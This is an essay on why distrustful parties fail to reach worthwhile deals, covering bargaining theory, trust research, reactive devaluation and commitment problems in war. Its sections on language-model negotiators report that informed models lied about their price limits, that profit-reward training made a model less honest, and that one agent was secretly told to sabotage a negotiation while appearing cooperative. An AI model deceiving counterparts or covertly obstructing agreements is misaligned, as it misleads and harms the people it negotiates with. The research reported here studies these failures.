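Suppose again that both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, a seller who values the object at *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼, and a buyer who values it at *v* bids ⅔*v* + 1/12. To see why the buyer bids less than his value, call his bid *x*. If he raises it slightly, he wins a few more sales, each worth *v* − *x* to him. But he also pays half of the increase in every sale that he would have won anyway. Since sellers' asking prices are spread evenly from ¼ upwards, these effects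 balance when

*v* − *x* = ½(*x* − ¼)

which gives the bid above. A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore bids about 0.48. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 by the same reasoning, so the two don't trade. If both had named their true values, they would have traded at 0.5 and gained 0.1 each.

A sale takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, which happens with probability 9/32, or about 28 per cent. A sale would be worthwhile half the time, but the sales that fail are the least valuable, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do better on average in this case. The parties can do much worse, though. If every seller asks for 1 and every buyer bids 0, nothing is sold, and nobody can gain by changing only their own offer.

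Ordinary self-interest is enough to cause these losses. Neither party is hostile or likely to break a promise, and each knows the true probabilities of the other's values. Each is right to distrust what the other says, since a buyer who claims the object is worth only 0.48 to him really values it at 0.6. More trust from the seller would not help for long, because a buyer who expected the seller to believe him would have reason to claim an even lower value.

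A fixed price removes the reason to exaggerate. If the price is 0.5 and each party only answers yes or no, both can answer honestly. They then realise 75 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) reports that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

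The farms negotiate over two goods, which can change the result. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two parties who can trade two different assets and pay each other. If each party owns one asset, fully efficient trade can be possible when the assets are complements (worth more together than separately) but is impossible when they are substitutes (worth less together than separately). If one party owns both assets, the results are reversed.

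For example, suppose A owned the tractor, B owned the well, and each farm could earn far more with both. A farm would usually pay more to complete the pair than the other would need for giving up its one asset. That difference can cover the cost of making honesty worthwhile. If the well and the tractor could instead partly replace each other, a farm that already had one would pay less for the other, and some worthwhile trades would fail. So how much the farms lose by concealing their values depends partly on who owns what when they start to negotiate.

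### Settling the total or the shares first

A party may also resist a larger surplus because it expects to bargain from a weaker position afterwards. In the LessWrong post *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*, the user Nisan divides negotiation into a cooperative task, maximising the surplus, and a competitive task, allocating it. Nisan uses "mistake theory" for insisting on maximising the surplus first, since anyone who objects seems to be making a mistake, and "conflict theory" for insisting on settling the allocation first. A party's choice between them may depend less on its general outlook than on whether it expects its bargaining position to improve or worsen once the parties have secured the larger surplus.

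Suppose the farms can pay each other, and A has to sell its old ploughing equipment before it can specialise in vegetables. Before the sale, each farm would get 30 without a deal, and an equal division of the surplus gives each 80. After the sale, A would get only 10 without a deal. The trade still produces 160 in total, but an equal division of the surplus now gives A 10 + 60 = 70 and B 30 + 60 = 90. A therefore has good reason to keep its equipment until B agrees to a price. B may take this for hostility or stubbornness, although A wants the trade as much as B does.

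Nisan's political example is Proposition E, which San Francisco's voters approved in March 2020. It limited new office space in proportion to new affordable housing, so supporters of affordable housing could secure a favourable allocation before the offices were built. Critics expected it to reduce construction of both offices and affordable housing, because fees from office construction help pay for affordable housing.

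Abram Demski criticised this two-stage picture in a review of the post, because players who think ahead work backwards from the last decision. If the farms choose the surplus first, each will think mainly about the coming dispute over shares, as A did when it kept its equipment. If they settle the shares first, both will then want the largest surplus. Someone who cares most about surplus should therefore be happy to settle the shares first, which is the reverse of Nisan's labels. Demski also pointed out that the picture takes the disagreement point as given, while in one of Nash's bargaining games the players first make threats that determine it.

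Demski preferred to define the two camps by which goal they consider more important. People who think nearly all available outcomes are already close to the Pareto frontier will care most about allocation, because they see little else to gain. Negotiators with the fixed-pie belief are in this position.

Demski's argument for settling the shares first is convincing when both sides can see the gains they have agreed to share. If the farms pool all their earnings and split them equally, neither benefits from hiding how much the well is worth to it. But if they divide the gains according to what each farm reports, each does best by understating its own gain, so the disclosure problem returns.

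### Evidence on trust and information sharing

If fear of exploitation keeps negotiators from revealing their priorities, those who trust each other should reveal more and find better deals. Some early studies found that trust improved negotiated outcomes, but others, including one by Kimmel, Pruitt and colleagues in 1980, found no relation between trust and the parties' joint outcome.

Kong, Dirks and Ferrin (2014), in *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations*, combined 38 independent samples from 32 papers. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to have good intentions or behave well. They predicted that trusting negotiators would share more information, make fewer extreme offers and reach better joint outcomes, but that the person who trusts would benefit less, because the other party can exploit what it learns. The combined evidence gave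 these predictions considerable support. The effects depended on how much the parties could gain by trading one issue against another, on whether trust was mutual, and on how the studies defined trust.

A correlation between trust and joint gains doesn't prove that trust caused the gains. Some studies asked people after the negotiation how much they had trusted the other party during it, and people may remember more trust after a good deal. A cooperative partner could also produce both the trust and the good deal. To separate these explanations, researchers have to manipulate trust before the parties talk.

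Kong and colleagues found no study designed to test whether trusting benefits the person who trusts. In the farm example, whether A gains by being open depends entirely on B, since an open A earns 80 if B is open too and 40 if B is not.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested how honestly language models bargain when they have private information. Two copies of the same model played a buyer and a seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each had a price limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the average of the two, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure. The study ran 320 negotiations with each of five models and varied whether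 each side knew the other's limit.

In every condition, 97.5 to 100 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the range of possible seller limits never overlapped with the range of possible buyer limits. For rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 would have suited every pair. The high deal rate is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do when a worthwhile deal might not exist.

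When only one side knew both limits, the side that knew less did better with all five models. Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of the surplus.

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
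| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers and the informed agents gave way. The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller that could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and got that price.

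The uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint for credulity, yet they got the better deals. Either their trust in what the other side said had little effect on their offers, or the scores measure that trust poorly. When neither side knew the other's limit, agents from four of the five models scored on the sceptical side of the midpoint.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. After training as a buyer, it moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. One of the two algorithms they used to train sellers lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.72 and raised the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. That seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points. When a single trained model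 played both sides, it too closed fewer deals than before, which in one condition reduced total gains from 90 to 83 per cent of what was available.

Some of the measured fall in honesty may only be harder bargaining. In one example, a trained seller's opening message included a bland mention of a fair price and asked $7.00 for salt worth $6.17 to the buyer, and the judge scored the message 0 for honesty. A high asking price isn't a lie in Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, where everyone expects offers to differ from true values. Still, the training shows that agents rewarded for profit can learn harmful bargaining habits without being told to deceive.

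### Packages and mediators

A suspicious negotiator can reveal its priorities through its offers. Suppose A offers B a choice of three packages, each worth 70 to A.

| A's part of the package | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven eighths of the well | 70 | 82.5 |
| Three quarters of the well and half the tractor | 70 | 45 |
| Five eighths of the well and the whole tractor | 70 | 7.5 |

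B chooses the package that gives it the whole tractor, from which A can infer that B cares more about the tractor. If B had shared A's priorities, each package would have been worth 30 to B and it would have had no reason to prefer one. If B realises that A values the packages equally, it also learns that A would exchange an eighth of the well for half the tractor. But B doesn't learn that A would get only 30 without a deal, so it can't tell how far it could push A's share down.

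Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, argue that multi-issue offers give distrustful negotiators another way to find joint gains. Even a single offer can give the other side clues about a negotiator's priorities, since they can compare what the negotiator asked for with what the negotiator could have asked for. Over a series of offers, negotiators tend to concede on the issues that matter less to them and hold firm on the rest. Some reach good deals through this kind of trial and error without working out the other side's priorities.

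In a meta-analysis of 42 samples with 1,728 pairs, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between joint gains and the use of package offers, which cover several issues at once. The correlation for single-issue offers was −0.23. The correlation for package offers was still 0.31 after controlling for direct information sharing and competitive behaviour. It was about the same in Western and non-Western samples, but only 0.09 among MBA students, which was not statistically significant. Sharing information directly had no clear effect of its own, though it tended to help in the samples where package offers helped.

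These correlations don't show whether packages cause joint gains or whether skilled negotiators use more of them. Earlier experiments are better evidence of causation. Researchers told some negotiators to make only package offers and others to settle one issue at a time, and those making packages did better. But part of this advantage is mechanical, because once the farms have agreed to split the well, they can no longer trade it for the tractor.

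Yao and colleagues also manipulated trust in an experiment and found that low trust led negotiators to make more package offers. A distrustful party may therefore make package offers without being prompted. The evidence for making several offers at once is weaker. In experiments published in 2019, Leonardelli and colleagues compared opening with one package offer to opening with several. Opening with several influenced the final outcome more but had mixed effects on joint gains.

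A mediator can also make disclosure less risky by hearing each side in private. Suppose the mediator asks each farm whether it would accept the well for A and the tractor for B, and announces the answers only if both say yes. If A says yes and B says no, B never learns that A was willing. As with a fixed price, neither farm gains by lying about a single proposal chosen in advance. But the mediator may have to guess which proposal to make, and if the farms expect further proposals, each may reject an acceptable one in the hope of something better.

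For the sale of a single object, a mediator could ask both parties for their exact values. In the example with values between 0 and 1, honest reports are an equilibrium if the mediator approves a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, and sets the price at a third of the sum of *s*, *v* and ½. This produces the same sales at the same prices as Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, so the mediator removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't recover any of the lost sales. If the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.6, the mediator must refuse the sale even though it knows both would benefit. If the parties expected it to approve such sales, they would start to exaggerate again.

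The parties also need to know what the mediator wants. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated what a profit-maximising broker would do if the parties could trade only through him. In the same example, he would allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least ½. This happens one time in eight, and these sales produce half of the possible gains. The broker keeps half of the gains from these sales, so the buyer and seller together receive a quarter of what they could have gained.

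## Which offers distrustful parties accept

A party that receives an offer can judge its worth partly from the other side's choice to make it. Suppose farm B offers farm A a half share in a new well in return for the use of A's tractor. If B is dealing fairly, the deal is worth 60 to A. If B is exploitative, it knows from measuring the water that little is left, and the deal is worth 10 to A. A gets 30 by refusing. B will hand over the share in either case, so A does not have to worry about a broken promise.

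Before the offer, A thought there was a 40 per cent chance that B was exploitative. If A keeps that estimate, the offer is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, and A should accept. But an owner who knows that a well is failing is keener to sell a share in it. If exploitative neighbours make such offers three times as often as fair ones, the chance that this one is exploitative is

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 2/3

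The offer is then worth only about 27, so A should refuse. The terms are the same, but A now accounts for who tends to propose them.

| How often exploitative neighbours make the offer, relative to fair ones | Chance that B is exploitative | Value of the offer to A |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 25% | 47.5 |
| Equally often | 40% | 40 |
| 2.25 times as often | 60% | 30 |
| 3 times as often | 67% | 26.7 |

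Better terms may not help B. Suppose B improves the offer so that a fair deal would be worth 75 to A. A neighbour who knows that the well is nearly dry loses little by promising a larger share of it, so such generous offers might come from exploitative neighbours five times as often. The improved offer is then worth 25 to A, less than the original. An offer that exploitative neighbours would rarely make, such as one that lets A test the well first, is worth more to A even on the same terms.

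On these figures, A is right to refuse, but one in three such offers comes from a fair neighbour, and A loses 30 each time it refuses one of those. A also has to guess the ratio, and if it guesses too high and refuses every offer, it falls into a learning trap.

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* (a lemon is a bad used car) showed that this inference can stop a whole market. The three-to-one ratio in the farm example was an assumption, whereas Akerlof derived the buyer's suspicion from the seller's decision to sell at the going price.

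Suppose used cars are worth anything from 0 to 100 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should change hands. Only the owner knows a car's quality, so all cars must have the same price. At a price of 60, owners sell only if their cars are worth 60 or less to them. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to buyers, so nobody will pay 60. Lowering the price doesn't help, because at any price the cars on offer are worth, on average, only three quarters of that price to buyers, so no car sells.

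This result holds only when the seller knows something that affects the object's value to the buyer and the buyer cannot check it. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model of a sale, by contrast, each party knows what the object is worth to them, and some worthwhile sales take place. In Akerlof's model, buyers purchase no cars even though they are certain that every car is worth buying at some price.

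The collapse also depends on how much quality varies and how large the gain from trade is. If the cars were worth between 50 and 100 to their owners, every owner would sell at 100, and the average car would be worth 112.5 to a buyer, so the whole market would work. It would also work with the original range if each car were worth at least twice as much to a buyer as to its owner. So a distrustful buyer needs to consider how likely the worst case is, how bad it would be, and how much a fair deal would gain.

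Akerlof's sellers don't have to be malicious, since each keeps their car only if it is worth more than the price. The farm example has the same structure, with two kinds of neighbour instead of a range of cars.

### The no-trade theorem

In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved more generally that private information alone cannot give rational people a reason to trade, whether one side has it or both.

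For example, suppose two farmers each own a well, and each well is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 1 to 10. A well is worth the same to either farmer, but only its owner knows its value. The average well is worth 5.5, but a farmer will agree to swap only if their own well is poor, so a farmer whose well is worth 4 can't count on gaining from a swap. Suppose both farmers agree whenever their wells are worth 6 or less. The well received in a swap is then worth 3.5 on average, so a farmer with a 4, 5 or 6 should refuse. That leaves wells worth 1 to 3, which average 2, so a farmer with a 3 should refuse as well. Repeating this reasoning leaves only farmers with wells worth 1 willing to swap, and they gain nothing by it.

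The theorem has these assumptions:

- Before anyone received private information, the parties had no gains left to make by trading.
- They would have agreed on the probabilities at that point.
- No party likes risk for its own sake.
- It is common knowledge that every party is willing to trade, meaning that all know it, all know that all know it, and so on.

The first assumption matters most for bargaining, because it fails when there is a cooperative gain. Suppose each well lies closer to the neighbour's fields, and is therefore worth 2 more to the neighbour than to its owner. Farms whose wells are worth up to 5 to them can now agree to swap, which covers 25 per cent of pairs. If each well is worth 4 more to the neighbour, the limit rises to 9, which covers 81 per cent. Suspicion about the other side's well still prevents some swaps, even though both farms would gladly have signed a binding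 agreement, before measuring their wells, to swap whatever they found.

Floyd Spence argued against any arms treaty that the Soviet Union would accept. His argument resembles the no-trade theorem but leaves out the theorem's assumption that the parties have no joint gains to make. Soviet willingness to sign would have been a sufficient reason to refuse only if that assumption held for the two countries.

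### Reactive devaluation

Psychologists call the tendency to value a proposal less because an opponent made it reactive devaluation, a term Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger used in 1988. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her co-workers asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear arms reductions by both superpowers. They told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from a group of unspecified policy analysts, and the rest that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

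| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favourable to the United States or even-handed |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Later studies found the same reaction in a conflict closer to the participants' own lives. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews gave a peace plan written by the Israeli side a lower rating when told it came from the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

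Nationality was only part of the explanation, because Jewish hawks were also suspicious of Israel's dovish government, whose policy they opposed. When the researchers credited a proposal to that government, the hawks thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Israeli Arabs also thought it bad for their people and good for the other side, but Jewish doves did not see it as bad for theirs.

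In another experiment, students at Stanford University rated plans for the university to sell its South African assets in protest against apartheid. They gave the plan that the university eventually adopted higher ratings while it was still hypothetical than after the university announced it.

### Bias or reasonable inference

The farm example shows that a rational party may value an offer less because of who makes it, although this reaction, called reactive devaluation, is usually listed as a cognitive bias. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, makes the same point about uncertain proposals, where an adversary's support can be useful information. It credits the point partly to Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), so one of the psychologists who named the effect seems to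 have thought it was not always a mistake.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion of Gorbachev would justify the result of the arms experiment. Suppose a person thinks the plan is 80 per cent likely to be at least even-handed when neutral analysts propose it, but 44 per cent likely when Gorbachev does. This difference is reasonable if the person believes Gorbachev would be about five times as likely to propose the plan if it put the United States at a disadvantage than if it did not. That suspicion is strong, but not absurd for an American during the Cold War. The calculation is only an illustration, because the experiment measured shares of people, not anyone's degree of belief.

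Pedestrians were also badly placed to judge such a plan on its merits, which even officials found hard. In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the Reagan administration debated the proposal for more than a month. Reagan's reply then addressed only the first part of the proposal.

Peace plans also contain vague terms, and it can be sensible to interpret these according to who wrote them. "Security arrangements" might mean joint patrols if one party wrote the plan and a permanent garrison if another did. Maoz and colleagues' third study examined how such differences in interpretation contribute to the effect. Their participants were wrong about who had written the plans only because the researchers had misled them, and such false information can lead a rational person to undervalue a good plan.

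The Stanford result is harder to explain in this way, since the students wanted to put pressure on South Africa and the plan's terms were the same before and after the announcement. Perhaps the students inferred from the university's choice that it would give up little under the plan, or that it might give more if they held out. Or people may lose interest in a concession once they can have it.

*Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011) provides more direct evidence of bias. Participants tended to think less of a concession that a professor had offered than of one the professor had not offered. This tendency was significantly weaker when they first thought about an important personal value. That exercise gave them no information about the professor, so it should not have affected a purely rational inference. A second study replicated the result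 and found that the exercise did not work by improving participants' opinion of the professor's motives or by making them feel more deserving. The researchers also ruled out distraction and better mood, and concluded that the cause was probably motivational.

Still, the experiment does not show how much devaluation would have been justified. The professor's choice of concession may have carried some information, and participants who felt better about themselves may have ignored it. To measure the bias, researchers would need to compare how suspicious participants were with how suspicious a well-informed participant should have been. The experiments on peace plans and arms reductions don't provide that standard either.

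A party's reaction to an offer can also be evidence of the offer's value. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read that the other side had either accepted or rejected a concession proposed by their own side. The reported reaction affected how readers rated the concession. Their own side made the proposal in both versions, so distrust of the proposer cannot explain the difference. Readers who hold the fixed-pie belief would treat the opponent's acceptance as bad news. But *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* found that people can overcome this belief if they understand that an agreement must be balanced to be implemented successfully. The other side's approval is then partly a reason to accept.

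### Offers whose value the recipient knows

In the experiments so far, parties could reasonably doubt what a proposal was worth. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes TASMAN, an experiment with language-model agents that removes this doubt. Each agent can calculate exactly what an offer is worth to it, whoever makes it.

Five agents represent organisations negotiating over a project. In the first game, a logistics company wants permits for small freight depots on Chicago's kerbs and must negotiate with the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The agents negotiate five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible packages. Each agent has private scores for the options, worth at most 100 in total, and its own disagreement payoff. In the main set of games, this payoff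 is between 60 and 70 for honest agents.

The agents take turns proposing a package, and the others vote simultaneously. A package passes if at least four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer. If no package passes within 15 rounds, there is no deal.

One agent, the aviation board, secretly wants the negotiation to fail. Its disagreement payoff is above 100, so no package can satisfy it. Its instructions tell it to keep its words and votes consistent with its public role, and warn that the others will ignore a party that blocks everything. Every game has at least seven packages acceptable to all four honest agents, who could pass any of them without the aviation board's vote.

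Sarker and colleagues ran ten series in each condition, with the same parties playing 20 different games in a row in each series. In their main setting, two honest agents are hard bargainers and two are pragmatic deal-makers. In a second setting, with new scores, only one honest agent is a hard bargainer.

After each game, agents in most conditions give every other party a trust score between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5. Only these scores carry over to the next game, since the agents do not see old transcripts. The researchers compared three ways of producing them:

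- In the free-form method, the agent rates each party by whatever criteria it likes. The new score is 70 per cent of the old score plus 30 per cent of the latest rating.
- The rubric method uses the same formula, but the agent bases its rating on five measures, such as how often a party's rejection sank a package that would otherwise have passed.
- In the beta reputation method, the agent counts good and bad acts, such as keeping a commitment or contradicting an earlier promise to accept. A program then calculates trust as (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

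In the last formula, each game with any evidence adds one unit, split between good and bad in proportion to the counts. Older evidence shrinks by a tenth after every game. The score of a party with a perfect record rises to 0.67 after one game and 0.74 after two.

Some agents saw only their scores and a definition of trust. Others also received guidance on how to use the scores. According to this guidance, an adequate package backed by trusted parties is probably near the best an agent can get, but the same package from a distrusted party should make the agent doubt that party's motive. These agents also received advice to satisfy everyone else instead of trying to win over a party that would never agree.

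### Finding the obstructor and still missing the deal

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning turned on, because these models often failed to agree and rarely or never accepted a package worth less than no deal. In the main setting, agents gave the obstructor their lowest trust score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. The free-form method worked best for Gemini and worst for Grok, while the opposite was true of the rubric. The beta method averaged above 89 per cent in every condition of that setting.

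Agents also accepted packages from highly trusted proposers 9 to 40 percentage points more often than packages from distrusted ones, counting only packages that met the voter's disagreement payoff. Trust may not explain all of this difference, because the packages from distrusted proposers may have been worth less to the voters even when they met that payoff.

But identifying the obstructor did not reliably lead to more deals. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement. Where agents produced their own scores, it uses those free-form scores.

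| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Own scores, no guidance | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Own scores and guidance | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Guidance, random scores | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

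Without guidance, no method of scoring trust raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points across the three methods and two settings. In the setting with one hard bargainer, the honest agents' average gain over their disagreement payoffs also rose by more than 40 per cent with free-form or beta scores.

The last two rows are controls, which test whether the guidance would have worked without real information about the parties. With every score fixed at 0.5, agreement was lower than with no scores in three of the four cases. Random scores changed agreement by −3 to +10 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Agents did better with scores they had worked out than with random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. The guidance alone may still have raised agreement in some cases, since the 10-point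 increase came from Grok with random scores and one hard bargainer. Grok's own free-form scores added another 13 points, a significant difference.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the trust-agreement gap. They define it as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instruction about using them, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase.

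They found such a lower bound by giving guided Grok agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had produced. With one hard bargainer and beta scores, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. The same scores could have prevented at least 47 per cent of the failures. Part of this gap may reflect the undoing of harm caused by considering scores, because Grok agreed in 45.5 per cent of games when it had none to consider. With two hard bargainers, the bounds were only 3.5 to 8 points and not statistically significant.

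### Why trust did not settle the vote

Many games failed by a single vote. An honest agent proposed a package that all honest agents could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the obstructor. This happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's.

If the obstructor is certain to reject an honest proposal, the proposal passes only if every other voter accepts it, so each of them has a veto. Knowing who the obstructor is should therefore make an honest agent more careful about rejecting an adequate package. Agents sometimes concluded instead that the deal would fail whatever they did. The agents who cast the deciding rejection usually distrusted the obstructor, but they recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that their own vote was decisive.

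Agents also rejected adequate packages that the obstructor had proposed. One Gemini agent reasoned that its low trust in the aviation board made a deal "objectively bad for me", although the scores did not depend on who proposed the deal. If enough of the others would have voted for the package, such a rejection gives the obstructor what it wants.

Even when the value of an offer is certain, trust may help an agent predict what will happen if it refuses. For example, one Grok agent rejected a package worth 77 to it, when no deal was worth 67, and mentioned the proposer's trust score of 0.29. If it hoped for a later package worth 90, it needed at least a 43 per cent chance of getting one. That would have been optimistic, since only about half of Grok's games ended in any deal. Distrust lowered the value of accepting in the earlier farm example, but here it could only affect the value of waiting,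 which a persistent obstructor usually makes less attractive.

The guidance seems to have helped Grok's agents see this. Given the same scores, its hard bargainers accepted more of the honest offers, and when they settled, they argued more often that the obstructor would keep blocking. Proposers also designed 41 to 52 per cent of packages to pass without the distrusted party's vote, compared with at most 13 per cent when agents had no trust scores.

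Gemini identified the obstructor more accurately with free-form scores but used the information less. It ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74 to 94 per cent of its deciding rejections, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, with guidance and one hard bargainer, but guidance made no significant difference compared with scores alone. The conclusion that trust helps only with guidance therefore rests mainly on Grok's results.

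The agents also disagreed about what made a party trustworthy. With free-form scores and guidance, Grok's hard bargainers gave the obstructor an average score of 0.56, while its deal-makers gave an average of 0.31. Hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability, and deal-makers took it as unwillingness to cooperate. The rubric and the beta method largely removed this disagreement by giving every agent the same definition of trustworthiness.

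Greater initial suspicion barely changed how often Grok's agents reached agreement. Agents that began with trust of 0.1 had an agreement rate of 51.5 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for those that began at 0.9, and they identified the obstructor 14 percentage points more often. Both groups had guidance and updated their trust scores after every game, so this is some evidence that initial distrust matters less when parties keep learning about each other.

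The experiment gives trust an unusually large role because of how the researchers instructed the hard bargainers. They told these agents to give no weight to the approaching deadline and to reject a merely adequate package without strong evidence that "these specific parties" had given all they would. An agent without trust scores is therefore instructed to hold out, while the trust-score guidance gives an agent the kind of reason the prompt allows for accepting. Agents with simpler instructions might gain less from trust scores.

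The other models also suggest that trust scores are not essential. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores, and almost never accepted a deal worth less than its disagreement payoff. Its hard bargainers rejected 58 per cent of adequate offers, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini's and 81 per cent for Grok's. By contrast, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed in 99.5 per cent of games, but often because agents accepted packages that left them worse off than no deal.

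## Promises that may not be kept

A may know exactly what a deal promises and still doubt that B will carry it out. In the farm trade, A gives up the tractor in April and relies on B to leave the water alone in July. Suppose B breaks its promise and takes three quarters of the water. A then ends the season with 20 and B with 95, instead of 80 each.

If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability *q*, the trade is worth

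80*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 60*q*

to A. This is more than the 30 A gets without a deal if *q* is above 1/6. But the farms could also split the well and the tractor evenly, which gives each 50. Assume that the even split is secure, because they share both things day by day and either can stop as soon as the other does. The trade is then better for A only if *q* is above 1/2.

| A's estimate of *q* | Value of the trade to A | A's choice if B offers only the trade | A's choice if the even split is also available |
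|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | No deal | Even split |
| 40% | 44 | Trade | Even split |
| 60% | 56 | Trade | Trade |

Between 1/6 and 1/2, A still reaches an agreement, but distrust makes A choose one that produces 100 in total instead of 160. Even a broken trade would produce 115, because B makes good use of the tractor, but A would bear the loss.

B earns 15 more by breaking its promise. If it cares only about this season's income, it will take the water, so *q* is A's estimate of the chance that B has some other reason to keep its word.

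### Fearon's commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how this kind of distrust can lead to war even when states know each other's motives perfectly. Two states may fail to agree on a settlement that both prefer to fighting if one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

Fearon's simplest example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. States are in a similar position if attacking first greatly improves their chances of winning. Suppose whichever of two equal states attacks first wins with probability 0.65, and fighting leaves each side worse off by a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Each state then expects a surprise attack to gain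 it 0.55 of that value. No peaceful division can give both that much, so at least one always has a reason to attack. Fearon doubted that this alone often causes wars, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

He thought shifts in power mattered more. Suppose two states divide an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. State A would win a war fought this year with probability 0.3, but a war fought in any later year with probability 0.7. The winner takes all future income, and war costs each side 1.

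If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, A can demand 80 per cent of the income each year from next year on, because B would then expect only 2 from fighting. Even if A gives B everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B. So B attacks, and A expects 2 from the war. Both would have preferred a permanent division that gave B 65 per cent, worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A. But B knows that A would be strong enough to demand more next year.

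In general, B attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *c* is B's cost of war and δ is the weight each state gives to next year's income. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side 0.01. B doesn't attack because it expects A to invade later. It attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, so signals of A's good motives would not solve the problem.

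A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, though both sides had clearly wanted to avoid it. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. The tractor is a small example of the last, since A has nothing left to withhold once B has finished ploughing.

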